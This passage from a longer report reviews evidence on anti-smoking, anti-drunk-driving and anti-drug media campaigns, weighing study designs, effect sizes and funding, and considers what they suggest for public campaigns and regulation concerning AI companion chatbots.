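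McAfee and colleagues (2013), in *The Lancet*, had reached similar figures for the first year alone, with 1.6 million quit attempts and 100,000 lasting quits. Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, found an increase in quit attempts using a separate federal survey, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of the original panel.

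The estimate of quit attempts therefore looks fairly solid, but less so the estimate of lasting quits, which relies on a relapse rate taken from other research. Smokers reported their own quitting, and someone who tried in three different quarters counts three times in the 16.4 million. The researchers measured only television exposure, so they may have underestimated how much of the campaign people saw.

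### The Real Cost

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched The Real Cost in February 2014 for teenagers who had not started smoking or had only experimented. Its advertisements dealt with cosmetic damage, toxic chemicals and the loss of control caused by addiction. In a telephone survey of 1,125 adolescents, 88% recalled at least one of four advertisements, according to *Impact of The Real Cost Campaign on Adolescents' Recall*.

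Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, asked young people how often they had seen the advertisements and followed them until early 2016. Those with high exposure had 30% lower odds of trying a cigarette. The researchers estimated that the campaign had prevented about 348,000 young people from starting, with a confidence interval of 332,000 to 365,000. That interval is implausibly narrow, because the odds ratio's confidence interval, 0.55 to 0.91, is compatible with anything from 9% to 45% lower odds.

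Duke, MacMonegle and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of The Real Cost Media Campaign on Youth Smoking Initiation*, measured exposure by television rating points instead of by what young people remembered seeing. They followed 5,103 young people in 75 television markets for nearly three years, while the average weekly television dose ranged from 22 to 150 points. Each additional 3,500 points between one survey and the next was associated with 31% lower odds of starting to smoke. Depending on how they measured exposure, the researchers estimated that the campaign had prevented between 380,000 and 587,000 young people from trying a cigarette. About 733,000 American youths a year were smoking their first cigarette, so the estimated range is equivalent to six to ten months of new starters.

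The researchers also checked whether the heavily exposed teenagers were just more cautious. If so, they should have been less likely to try marijuana too, but exposure to the advertisements had no link with marijuana use. This makes general caution a poor explanation, although it can't rule out something that affected only tobacco, such as a local change in how shops sold cigarettes. Young people who had experimented with cigarettes before the study were also more likely to drop out, and nobody knows how many of the "prevented" teenagers started smoking a few years later.

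The same organizations helped produce much of this evidence. Staff of RTI International, a research institute, worked on the evaluations of Tips and The Real Cost, and CDC and FDA employees were among the authors. The FDA paid for the 2019 study. This doesn't make the results wrong, but independent teams have checked them less often than the number of papers might suggest.

### What the successful campaigns had in common

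All three bought a great deal of advertising and kept buying it. Dividing rating points by 100 gives the average number of chances each person had to see an advertisement:

| Campaign | Dose | Chances to see an ad, per person | Estimated effect of that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "truth" | 10,000 points, built up over years | 100 | 20% lower risk of a first cigarette |
| Tips | 1,200 points in three months | 12 | 3.9 percentage points more smokers trying to quit |
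| The Real Cost | 3,500 points in about eight months | 35 | 31% lower odds of a first cigarette |

More advertising brings diminishing returns. In the Tips model, the effect grows with the square root of the amount of advertising, so doubling the effect takes four times as much. In that model, 4,000 points of advertising in a quarter raised quit attempts by about 7 percentage points, less than twice the gain from 1,200.

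The message probably matters as well, but the evidence for that is weaker. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (Wilson, Avila Tang and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 84 studies, 19 of them on media campaigns. Graphic advertisements shown often and over a long period reduced adult smoking. Large campaigns about the tobacco industry's manipulation and deception reduced the number of young people who started smoking. Two heart disease campaigns that covered smoking among other subjects had no consistent effect on smoking. These campaigns differed in budget, audience and decade as well as message, so nobody can say how much the message contributed.

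Messages attacking the tobacco industry have an obvious appeal for teenagers, who may dislike being fooled even more than being lectured about health. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* found that "truth" strengthened anti-smoking beliefs among both high-risk and low-risk youth, while the tobacco industry's rival campaign did so only among low-risk youth. But The Real Cost reached similar results with messages about health and loss of control, so a campaign can work without attacking the industry.

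Tips also directed people to a quitline, where they could get counseling, nicotine gum and patches. The Inquirer reports that calls usually rose by about 30% in the weeks after a burst of advertising. Someone moved by an advertisement could call within a minute, before the feeling wore off.

Finally, the campaigns ran alongside laws and taxes that also discouraged smoking. Wilson and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as high for price increases and moderate for media campaigns and public smoking bans. Among young people, a 10% rise in price cut smoking by 1% to 14%, depending on the study. Wilson and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate the effect of warning labels on packs, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting a label on a chatbot to do much by itself.

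### What happened when the money stopped

Florida ended its own "truth" campaign after a few years. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared six telephone surveys from the campaign years, 1998 to 2001, with two later ones. Smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 smoking had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over.

The delay could mean that the campaign's influence wore off only as new teenagers grew up without it. The national "truth" advertisements were also still running, which may have hidden the loss at first. The study had no comparison state, so something else may have caused the rise. Advertising effects faded faster in Australia, where monthly data allowed closer tracking. Wilson and colleagues cite a study there in which an extra 1,000 rating points cut adult smoking by 0.8% within two months, but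 the effect disappeared quickly.

Tips is the most recent case. In April 2025 the US health department laid off the staff of the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which ran the campaign. The advertisements went off the air around September. Congress has kept funding the office: Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. CDC Programs* says that it approved level funding for the 2026 fiscal year. But as of July 2026, according to The Inquirer, the staff were still on paid leave while a lawsuit over the layoffs continued. The CDC had offered states $40 million to show old advertisements, down from the usual $65 million, and was not going to make new ones or buy national airtime. (If Tips cost $65 million in each year from 2012 to 2018, each lasting quit cost about $450.)

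Calls to quitlines then fell. One organization that runs them in 19 states, Guam and Washington, DC, received 25% fewer calls in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Calls fell by about 45% in Texas, 25% in California and 18% in New York. California and New York had kept running some of their own anti-smoking advertisements, so the smaller falls there are consistent with the idea that advertising increases calls. However, Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control* reports that some quitlines also cut their services, in some cases to a single counseling call with no free medication. These cuts may explain part of the fall in calls.

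It is too early to see an effect on smoking itself. Fortune (2026) reported that 9% of US adults smoked in 2025, the lowest figure yet, but the advertisements were on air for most of that year. There is also no national total for quitline calls, because the government let go the employee who compiled it.

These campaigns fared differently partly because of how they were funded. Settlement money created the foundation behind "truth". Fees that tobacco manufacturers and importers must pay cover the whole budget of the FDA center behind The Real Cost. Tips depended on a government office that a new administration could empty even after Congress had approved the money. The Inquirer reports that tobacco companies were giving millions to political groups linked to President Trump at the time, but says there is no definitive evidence that the donations ended the campaign. Tobacco fees don't guarantee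 a campaign's safety, since the FDA center also lost staff in 2025, though the government has since reversed most of those layoffs.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI companions

A funder with enough money could buy the advertising exposure a campaign needs. Teenagers are harder to reach through television than they were in 2000, but the FDA's newer advertisements against e-cigarettes suggest that a campaign can still influence them. FDA (2026) announced an estimate that these advertisements stopped 444,252 young people from starting to vape between 2023 and 2024, with a very wide confidence interval of about 74,000 to 815,000. Vaping is probably a closer parallel to AI companions than smoking is, because it is a newer product that spread among teenagers before anyone knew its long-term effects.

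The theme of industry manipulation could also carry over to AI companions. Campaigners could point to the warmth that companies build into their models, Meta's internal rules on "sensual" chats with children, and the planned transfer of Character.AI users' conversations to a company that had existed for one day. Advertisements about this conduct would not have to prove that companions damage mental health. They might not change behavior, though, because a teenager could be angry with the company and still love the character.

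The funding for "truth" would be harder to copy. It came from a joint settlement with the five largest cigarette manufacturers, whereas Character.AI settled its lawsuits separately and then went bankrupt. A similar fund would need money from larger AI companies and a foundation they didn't control to spend it.

The people in the Tips advertisements illustrated harms that decades of epidemiology had already established, and smoking kills about 490,000 Americans a year. Testimony about AI companions lacks comparable evidence. An advertisement in which a bereaved parent blames a chatbot would present the claim as fact, and although the parent may be right, the lawsuits ended without settling that question. The trials on dependence and loneliness offer no firmer basis, since most found small effects or none over a few weeks.

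Advice about AI companions would also be less clear than advice about smoking. A smoker can throw the pack away, and a teenager can refuse a first cigarette. But a lonely teenager may confide in a chatbot at night and use the same one for homework in the afternoon, so telling people never to start makes little sense. "Use it less" is vague, and researchers have not found a safe amount to recommend. The closest match to the quitline would be a message such as "if you are thinking about suicide, text this number". This gives people one clear way to reach a person, although the crisis interviews suggest that many would not use it.

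Farrelly, Davis and colleagues could estimate the effect of the "truth" campaign because students had been answering the same question about cigarettes every spring for years before the first advertisement appeared. A government that wanted similar evidence for a campaign about AI companions would have to start surveying people about their use of companions in every television market or region well before the campaign began.

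## Anti-drunk-driving campaigns and the part played by enforcement

Drunk-driving campaigns are easier to evaluate than most because researchers can use police crash records instead of relying on whether people remember the advertisements. But most of the campaigns studied ran in places where police were already stopping drivers, so it is hard to tell how much the messages did by themselves. If they worked mainly by telling drivers about police enforcement, campaigns about AI companions have much less to copy from them than if the messages worked alone.

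### Two reviews that seem to disagree

Elder, Shults and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving*, tried to isolate the effect of the media. They included only studies that used crash records or measured drivers' blood alcohol, and only if other efforts against drunk driving stayed roughly constant during the campaign or the researchers adjusted for changes in them. Eight studies qualified. The median relative fall in alcohol-related crashes was 13%, which would turn 100 crashes into 87, and the middle half of results ran from 6% to 14%.

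The campaigns were better run than usual. In five of the eight studies, the planners tested their messages on the target audience first, and most campaigns bought advertising time instead of relying on free slots. Elder and colleagues warn against expecting the same results from cheaper campaigns. They describe a California campaign to encourage moderation in drinking whose planners skipped the testing. More than a third of the people surveyed thought the advertisements promoted alcohol, and many mistook them for beer commercials.

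Two cities in Kansas provide some evidence that the messages themselves had an effect. Wichita's campaign paid for advertisements aimed at young men, which showed the milder consequences of drunk driving and how to avoid it. Stations in Kansas City ran the same advertisements as free public service announcements, which got about half the exposure, and the estimated effect was about half as large.

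Another study in the review suggests that publicity can add to the effect of policing. Police in South Australia had been running breath-testing checkpoints for several years when a seven-week campaign publicized them. The share of drivers over the legal limit in roadside surveys fell by 30%, after adjustment for the time of year.

Some of the other results are fragile. In Vermont, the share of high-risk male drivers with more than 0.05 grams of alcohol per deciliter of blood fell by 37% where the campaign ran and rose by 121% in the comparison counties. Subtracting one change from the other gives an impossible net fall of 158%. Dividing the two ratios instead (0.63 by 2.21) gives a fall of about 71%. Even that estimate is based on ten drivers above that level before the campaign and nine during it.

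Yadav and Kobayashi (2015), in *A systematic review*, added another decade of research and reached a more discouraging result. They pooled seven studies and found a relative risk of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.06), which means no change. But their collection also included eight studies that separated the effect of the media from that of the police, and there the median fall was 15.1%, slightly more than Elder and colleagues had found. (Three of those eight studies were also in the older review.)

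Most of the disagreement comes from how Yadav and Kobayashi pooled the studies. To get a comparable figure from each study, they calculated a ratio before and after each campaign, such as alcohol-related crashes as a share of all crashes. In two of the seven studies, that ratio could hardly show whether a campaign had worked. For one, they divided fatal alcohol-related crashes by all alcohol-related crashes, so if a campaign cut both by 13%, the ratio would not change. For the other, they divided deaths involving young male drunk drivers by all alcohol-related deaths, which has the same problem.

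Yadav and Kobayashi rated four of the seven pooled studies as low quality, and three of those four measured campaigns that came with extra policing. One evaluated a national campaign around Labor Day 2006 by comparing alcohol-related deaths that year (17,602) with the previous year's (17,590). A few weeks of advertising would need a very large effect to visibly change a national total for the whole year.

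The pooled figure is therefore poor evidence that campaigns fail, and Yadav and Kobayashi do not claim it proves this. The 13% figure is better evidence, but it describes well-made campaigns in heavily policed places, and studies of failed campaigns may have gone unpublished. Official interpretations also differ. Britain's College of Policing, whose summary draws on the review by Elder and colleagues, concludes that campaigns have no overall impact, though well-run ones combined with enforcement may help.

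Average effects can also conceal differences between groups. Yadav and Kobayashi describe a New Zealand campaign of frightening advertisements aimed mainly at young people. By one estimate, it had no effect on fatal crashes among men aged 15 to 34, the main target, while such crashes fell by 30% among men aged 35 to 54 and by 70% among women aged 25 to 34. A 70% fall is too large to attribute to advertising, so the estimate probably reflects some other influence. Still, the campaign apparently had the least effect on the people it was meant to scare.

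### Delivery at the roadside

Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa (2011), in *Meta-analysis of the effect of road safety campaigns on accidents*, covered campaigns on speeding, seat belts and other subjects as well as drinking. They averaged 119 results from 67 studies in 12 countries and estimated a 9% fall in accidents (confidence interval 6% to 12%). Their longer account, published by the Belgian road safety institute Vias, gives the estimate as 12% before they corrected for unpublished failures. To make the correction, they checked for a lopsided spread of results and added invented studies to balance it. This can't correct for weak designs, and more than half of the results in their wider database had no control group.

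Campaigns did better when they used roadside media, such as signs, or reached people individually, such as through discussions or addressed letters. Drunk-driving campaigns also did better than those on other topics. In some of the analyses, campaigns that lasted under a month or came with enforcement did better too. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a message works best close to the moment of the decision. A driver who sees a sign on the way to a bar can act on it that evening, but a television viewer may have forgotten the advertisement by the weekend. They did not test this explanation directly, and the planners who chose roadside signs may have differed from others in other ways.

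More recent reviews add little. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* (Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues, 2022) covers 35 earlier reviews and reports that police checkpoints reduced crashes by 17% and campaigns by 9%. The campaign figure comes from Phillips and colleagues, so it isn't new evidence. The 2022 review also found no evidence that further education for people who already have a license prevents crashes, which is a reason for caution about AI literacy lessons for people who already use chatbots. *Are Traffic Announcements Really Effective?*, a 2021 review, includes a newer evaluation from Ethiopia in which drivers reported less drunk driving after a campaign, but drivers who have just heard that drunk driving is shameful have a reason to report less of it.

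### How police checks strengthen a message

A driver deciding whether to take a taxi home compares its price with the expected cost of driving:

expected cost of being caught = believed chance of being caught × cost if caught

Suppose, hypothetically, that a taxi costs $30 and a conviction would cost the driver $2,000. If the driver thinks the chance of being caught is 1 in 500, the expected cost is $4, and driving looks cheaper than the taxi. At 1 in 20, the expected cost rises to $100, and the taxi looks cheaper. Few people do this calculation, but many have a rough sense of whether the police are around.

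An advertisement can make drivers believe for a while that they are more likely to be caught. They then find out from their own trips, and from friends, whether the police are there. Homel, McKay and Henstridge cite Britain's 1967 drunk-driving law, whose effect faded as people learned how small the risk of being caught was.

New South Wales introduced random breath testing on December 17, 1982, to keep drivers believing that they were likely to be caught if they drove drunk. Australian police can stop any driver and ask for a breath sample, whereas police in the United States generally need to see signs of drinking first. Drivers in New South Wales who have been drinking therefore can't avoid a test by driving carefully. Everyone who passes the stops can see them, and publicity tells the rest of the state about them. Most drivers tested are sober, and the purpose is to convince them that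 they would be caught if they weren't. *Policing the drink driver* (Australian Department of Infrastructure, 1986) sets out how police activity and publicity were expected to change behavior, and tests this with two public surveys from the first four months.

Fatal accidents in New South Wales initially fell by 48% after random breath testing began, according to Homel and colleagues, who analyzed daily records from 1976 to 1992 and adjusted for weather, road use and the economy. That effect lasted only about two months, but a smaller one seems to have persisted. Fatal crashes averaged 22.1 a week in the five years before testing and 17.2 in the five years after, a 22% fall, according to figures in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament. This comparison has no control group, so safer cars and roads may account for some of the fall. Reviews listed in the Global Road Safety Partnership's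 *Drink Drive FactSheet* (2025) found similar reductions, of 17% to 22%, for random testing and checkpoints generally.

Random breath testing must reach many drivers to keep reducing crashes. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) concluded that it reduces crashes permanently only if media coverage is sustained, at least one driver in three is tested each year, and the whole program is maintained. Later research suggests that more testing is needed. O'Hara, Paschall and Herd (2022), in *Determining a dosage threshold of drink-driving enforcement operations*, reviewed 21 studies. Two from Australia linked one test per licensed driver per year with fewer alcohol-related crashes than one test for every two or three drivers. The review found no reliable threshold elsewhere, and most of the studies had weak designs. In one study, the benefit of a checkpoint lasted about a week. Police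 can also let testing decline. *Boost police and RBTs*, from the Australian motoring organization NRMA, reports that testing in New South Wales had fallen 36% below its 2019 level.

Enforcement can also change what people think their friends approve of. *Young People, Alcohol and Driving in Two Australian States* (1992) compared young drivers in New South Wales, after six years of testing, with those in Western Australia, which had none. The New South Wales drivers were less likely to drink and drive, and more likely to believe that their peers would disapprove. The two states may have differed in other ways, but testing gives people an excuse not to drink and drive that doesn't make them seem timid, since they can say that the police are out tonight.

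### How much of the effect depends on enforcement

Hoekstra and Wegman (2011), in *Improving the effectiveness of road safety campaigns*, give a breakdown from a meta-analysis that makes enforcement look essential:

| Type of road safety campaign | Change in accidents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mass media alone | +1% | −9% to +12% |
| Mass media and enforcement | −13% | −19% to −6% |
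| Mass media, enforcement and education | −14% | −22% to −5% |
| Local campaigns addressed to individuals | −39% | −56% to −17% |

The last row is based on very few studies. Vaa, Assum and colleagues (2004) also report that television, radio and newspapers alone had no effect on accidents, but their finding may come from the same analysis as that row.

This seems to contradict Elder and colleagues, who found that media campaigns worked even when enforcement did not increase. But enforcement in their studies was usually strong already, so the campaigns could draw on a threat that drivers knew was real. Campaigns in places with few police cannot rely on that threat. Elder and colleagues could not tell whether the campaigns they studied would have worked without strong enforcement.

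It is less clear that publicity and enforcement strengthen each other's effects. Hoekstra and Wegman describe a study in which each reduced drunk-driving crashes, but the effect of combining them was no greater than the sum of the two. For speeding, only the combination had an effect. In the meta-analysis by Phillips and colleagues, the benefit of enforcement fell just short of statistical significance in the more cautious model. In the studies that Yadav and Kobayashi collected, campaigns with extra policing had a smaller median effect (8.6%) than campaigns for which researchers had isolated the effect of the media, and the results ranged from a 36% fall to a 15% rise. Extra policing often goes to places where drunk driving is getting worse, which could make it look less effective than it is.

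Laws also seem insufficient on their own. One of the reviews in *Do alcohol control policies work?* found that legal alcohol limits reduced traffic injuries only when governments combined them with other measures. The evidence best supports the limited claim that messages about drunk driving work where drivers have good reason to believe that someone is checking for it.

### The designated driver

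Enforcement discourages drunk driving through penalties, while designated-driver campaigns make it easier to avoid. Members of a group agree before going out that one of them will stay sober and drive the others home. The idea became widely known in the United States after 1988, when the Harvard School of Public Health persuaded television studios to write it into their programs. It required very little change in behavior, since everyone except the driver could drink as usual.

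Some evidence supports offering a substitute. Hoekstra and Wegman cite research in which the effectiveness of advertisements against drunk driving depended most on whether they suggested an alternative, such as a designated driver or another way home. Advertisements about driver fatigue showed the same pattern. Campaigns against speeding have no such alternative to offer, only the advice to slow down, and they have had more trouble.

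The effect of the Harvard campaign on crashes is almost unmeasured. It ran nationally, which left no region without it for comparison, and it overlapped with new drunk-driving laws and a higher drinking age. Alcohol-related deaths fell in the following years, but nobody knows how much of the fall was due to the television campaign. Systematic reviews have found no evidence that designated-driver and safe-ride programs are effective, which could mean that they don't work or that no one has tested them properly. Passengers with a ride home may also drink more, and some groups may choose whoever has drunk the least as the driver instead of someone sober.

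The idea spread widely and people liked it, which is an achievement for a campaign, but that does not show that fewer people died.

### What would correspond for AI companions

Breath tests have no equivalent for adults who confide in chatbots at home, but police also check the businesses that serve alcohol. O'Hara and colleagues include four studies of laws against serving drunk customers, in which officers made undercover visits to bars. The results were mixed. In one study, bar staff refused more drunk customers in the three months after the checks, and fewer arrested drivers named a bar or restaurant as the last place they had been drinking. Refusals then declined over the rest of the year.

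An AI company is more like a bar than a driver. A regulator could send testers who pose as 13-year-olds, as researchers already do, and fine companies whose chatbots respond with sexual content or encourage self-harm. Each company would then have to estimate its chance of being caught. Publicity could help by telling parents what the law requires and where to complain. But the effect on the company would come from the fines, and, as with bars, the checks would have to continue.

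The other parts of a drunk-driving program have rough equivalents, some of which need a law and some only a change to the product:

| Drunk driving | Nearest equivalent for companions | Law or design change? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal alcohol limit | Minimum age for open-ended companion chats | Law, or a company's own rule |
| Breath test | Age checks, and test conversations by a regulator | Law |
| Roadside sign | Message shown during the chat | Design change, which a law can require |
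| Friend who takes the car keys | Parental controls | Design change; parents have to use it |
| Car that is hard to drive drunk | Time limits and less clingy replies by default | Design change, which a law can require |
| Designated driver | A person agreed on in advance for bad nights | Neither; a campaign can promote it directly |

Age limits are the closest thing to an enforceable rule, but they apply to the company, not the teenager. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s under its own rule, which it can reverse. A teenager can also give a false age or switch to a general assistant that was not built for companionship.

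Messages during the chat look promising by analogy with roadside signs, since they arrive while the person is making the decision. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require companion chatbots to remind some or all users, at intervals, that they are talking to a machine. A road sign and a chat message differ in one important way, though. The highway agency that puts up the sign gains nothing if drivers ignore it, whereas the company that displays the reminder may earn more if users keep talking. (The experiments on such messages, covered later, test whether they change anything.)

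Defaults require the least effort from users. If a nightly limit is already on, someone who wants to talk longer has to turn it off. Parental controls are weaker because a parent has to set them up, but a campaign can ask for that step more clearly than it can ask for moderate use.

The designated driver may be the most useful idea for adults. Friends choose the driver before the first drink, and a campaign could similarly ask people to choose a friend or relative while they feel well and agree to call that person before turning to a chatbot on a bad night. This would not work for people who have nobody to choose, and they are among the most likely to depend on an AI companion. They would need a service instead, such as a helpline with enough staff to answer.

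### Where the comparison fails

Drunk drivers kill other people, which justifies stopping drivers at random, even sober ones, and gives friends a reason to object when someone drives drunk. Companion use mostly affects the person using it, so a friend who criticizes it may seem to be just judging the user for being lonely. Parents of young children have a stronger claim to step in, which is one reason rules for minors are easier to defend than rules for adults.

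Drunk driving is also a single act with a clear limit, such as a blood alcohol level of 0.05 or 0.08 grams per deciliter, and a driver can avoid the whole risk by taking a taxi. Harm from an AI companion, where it occurs, probably builds up over many conversations that aren't dangerous individually, except when the companion gives a dangerous reply in a crisis.

In this respect companion use is more like speeding, which many people do and see as normal and a matter of degree. This is discouraging, because *An investigation of the relationship between traffic enforcement and the perceived risk* (1998) concluded that deterrence probably does not explain drivers' choice of speed well. Hoekstra and Wegman report that many young drivers think speeding is acceptable and easy to get away with, and suspect that the government issues fines to raise money. Campaigners who tell teenagers to limit their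 use of chatbots should expect similar suspicion about their motives.

Finally, because using a companion is legal, the 9% and 13% falls in crashes are not reasonable forecasts for a companion campaign.

Campaigns can still lead to enforcement. Elder and colleagues cite a study of news coverage of drunk driving in the United States between 1978 and 1996. Crashes fell as coverage increased, but new laws that accompanied the coverage accounted for most of that link, and direct effects on drivers' behavior accounted for little of it. A campaign about AI companions might likewise achieve more by winning support for rules on companies than by persuading users to talk to their chatbots less. An evaluation that measured only users' behavior would miss that effect.

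## Campaigns that failed or made things worse

The US government spent more than $1 billion on a campaign to persuade teenagers not to use drugs, and the main evaluation found no evidence that its advertisements kept any of them from trying marijuana. Teenagers who recalled seeing more of the advertisements went on to have slightly weaker objections to the drug than those who recalled fewer. Researchers call this a boomerang effect, in which a message moves people toward the behavior it was meant to prevent.

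### The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign

Congress first funded the campaign in 1998 and put the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in charge. Congress appropriated $1.225 billion for it through 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office. The campaign aimed to teach 9- to 18-year-olds to reject drugs, prevent them from starting and persuade occasional users to stop. Its advertisements showed the consequences of drug use, taught ways to refuse an offer, or promoted alternatives such as sports. Others urged parents to talk to their children and keep track of where they were.

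The campaign failed despite heavy advertising. From September 1999 to June 2004, it bought enough to give the average young person 2.5 chances a week to see or hear an advertisement, or about 630 in all. Roughly 35% of these, or 220, were on television, more than twice the number that researchers linked to a 20% lower risk of smoking in the "truth" campaign.

Young people also noticed the advertisements. In *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006) reported for the research company Westat that the share who recalled seeing specific television spots at least once a week rose from 37% in 2000 to 74% in the first half of 2004. To check recall, the interviewers included some advertisements that had never aired. Only 11% of respondents claimed to have seen one of these, compared with 45% for the real ones.

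### What the evaluation found

*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports the core results. Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of young people at home up to four times, questioning 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth. They also interviewed parents. Respondents heard the sensitive questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen.

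The researchers had no survey from before the campaign and no unexposed group, since more than 94% of young people recalled at least one anti-drug message a month. They therefore compared those who recalled many advertisements with those who recalled few. Because these groups could differ in other ways, the researchers estimated how likely each person was to recall a lot of advertising, given their age, family, school record, television habits, taste for risk and other characteristics, and adjusted the comparison for that likelihood, known as a propensity score.

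They then looked for a favorable trend over time, a link between recall and attitudes in the same interview, and a link between recall in one interview and attitudes or drug use in the next. The last is the most useful because a later attitude can't cause an earlier memory.

Marijuana use hardly changed. Among those aged 12½ to 18, 7.8% had used it in the past month in 2000, 9.6% in 2002 and 8.2% in the first half of 2004. Heavier exposure did not go with less use, and it did not help existing users quit. Among young people who had never used marijuana, the results at the next interview leaned the wrong way:

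| Outcome at the next interview | Recalled less than one TV ad a month | Recalled 12 or more | Statistically significant trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would definitely not try marijuana | 83.0% | 80.1% | No |
| Thought few other young people used it regularly | 62.7% | 53.5% | Yes |
| Score for anti-marijuana social norms | 104 | 85 | Yes |
| Had started using marijuana | 10.4% | 12.1% | No |

The norms score combines what respondents thought their friends and parents expected of them. Its standard deviation is 100, so the gap is about a fifth of that. A broader measure, which counted anti-drug messages in all media, did show a significant link with intentions. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) reported that among those who recalled fewer than four messages a month, 82.3% later said they would definitely avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who recalled 12 or more.

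Orwin and colleagues made 60 of these delayed comparisons, counting both measures of exposure and each period separately. Ten were statistically significant, all of them unfavorable. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, probably in both directions. The comparisons overlap, so this is only a rough check. A hidden difference between the groups could also bias them all in the same direction. For example, teenagers already becoming interested in marijuana may have paid more attention to advertisements about it.

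The evidence that the campaign increased drug use is weaker. In the full sample, greater recall of the advertisements was associated with a higher rate of starting marijuana in only one period, after the campaign switched in October 2002 to harder-hitting advertisements about marijuana's consequences. That result was partly due to an unusually low rate of starting among the least exposed group, which Orwin and colleagues could not explain.

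Parents responded better, by their own accounts. Those who recalled more advertising reported more conversations with their children about drugs and more activities together. But their children's attitudes and drug use did not improve. Between 2000 and 2004, the share of young people whose parents reported at least two recent conversations about drugs rose from 79% to 85%, while the share of young people who remembered such conversations fell from 54% to 49%. An evaluation of a parents' guide to AI companions should therefore survey the children as well.

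### The dispute over the evaluation

The drug policy office rejected the findings in a letter that GAO printed with its review. It argued that advertisers rarely try to prove that their ads cause sales, because too many other things affect what people buy. GAO pointed out that the office had promised in 2001 that this evaluation would show how far the campaign had changed drug use. The studies of anti-smoking advertising that the office cited with approval also tested for a link between exposure and behavior.

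The office also argued that teenage drug use was falling. Monitoring the Future, a large annual survey of students, showed a 19% drop in illegal drug use over four years. But marijuana use in that survey began falling before the main phase of the campaign, and the survey did not ask students which advertisements they had seen. Teenage births and juvenile violent crime had fallen too, so the drop in drug use may have been part of a broader change.

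The office also suggested that the interviews had caused the harm. Psychologists have found that asking people about a future behavior can make them more likely to do it, and the survey asked the same children about drugs up to four times. This might have raised drug use among everyone surveyed, but it does not easily explain why those who recalled more advertisements did worse than those who recalled fewer. The explanation also weakens the office's case, because if four interviews could make a child curious about drugs, hundreds of advertisements might too.

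The office made a stronger case when it cited smaller studies with better results. In one, researchers randomly assigned 45 South Dakota high schools and the middle schools that fed them to a drug prevention course, the same course with extra lessons, or neither. The advertisements alone had no effect, but students who took the longer course and saw the advertisements every week were less likely to have used marijuana in the past month. In another study, in Lexington, Kentucky, and Knoxville, Tennessee, the redesigned advertisements reduced marijuana use among teenagers who sought out intense experiences, but not among others. GAO noted that a campaign could help some groups without having an overall effect.

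The evaluation could have missed a benefit that everyone gained equally, including people who saw only an advertisement or two. Orwin and colleagues thought this unlikely because the campaign's planners had assumed that repetition mattered. There is good evidence that the campaign did not work as intended and suggestive evidence that it did some harm. GAO advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until the office had credible evidence of success. Congress cut the budget from $99 million in 2007 to $60 million in 2008.

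### The relaunch as "Above the Influence"

The office had already rebranded the campaign in November 2005 as "Above the Influence", which presented avoiding drugs as a way for teenagers to stay independent and reach their goals. A survey of more than 3,000 students in 20 communities found that 8% of those who knew the campaign had taken up marijuana by the end of eighth grade, compared with 12% of those who didn't, according to Ohio State University's *National Anti-Drug Campaign Succeeds In Lowering Marijuana Use, Study Suggests* (2011). The students were not a random sample, and cautious students may have been more likely to remember the advertisements. In a passage reproduced in Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign*, the researchers acknowledge that self-reports are uncertain but conclude that the earlier campaign's possible harm had at least not reappeared.

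Carpenter and Pechmann (2011), in *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use*, avoided relying on students' memory of the advertisements by using the amount of advertising in each of 210 media markets. Eighth-grade girls in markets with more advertising had 33% lower odds of having used marijuana in the past month. If 6% would otherwise have used it, about 4% would have done so with more advertising. The campaign made little difference to eighth-grade boys or to either sex in grades 10 and 12. A benefit in one group out of six could be due to chance, although younger students could plausibly have been easier to influence because fewer had already made up their minds.

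### D.A.R.E. and the Montana Meth Project

D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) has sent police officers into American classrooms since 1983 to teach children to avoid drugs. West and O'Neal (2004) pooled evaluations of the original program and found no significant effect, and a review of *The Role of Law Enforcement Officers/Police in Drug Prevention within Educational Settings* lists theirs among four null results. Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review*, combined 20 studies and found an effect on drug use below the conventional statistical threshold for "small". The result was consistent across studies, so D.A.R.E. is unlikely to have worked well in some places and failed in others.

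Schools kept using D.A.R.E. anyway. More than 6,000 police agencies still teach it to over 1.2 million American students, according to *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* (2023). The organization began replacing its old lessons after its scientific advisers recommended a different curriculum in 2012, so the older results don't show whether the current version works. For nearly thirty years before that, the number of children taught showed only that schools and police liked the program. An AI literacy course could also reach a million students and have little effect.

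The Montana Meth Project made a more specific claim of success. The businessman Thomas Siebel founded it in 2005 to run graphic advertisements about methamphetamine, and his foundation gave more than $15 million in the first two years, according to Youth Today. On its *About Us* page, the organization still advertises a 77% fall in first-time use among teenagers since the project began.

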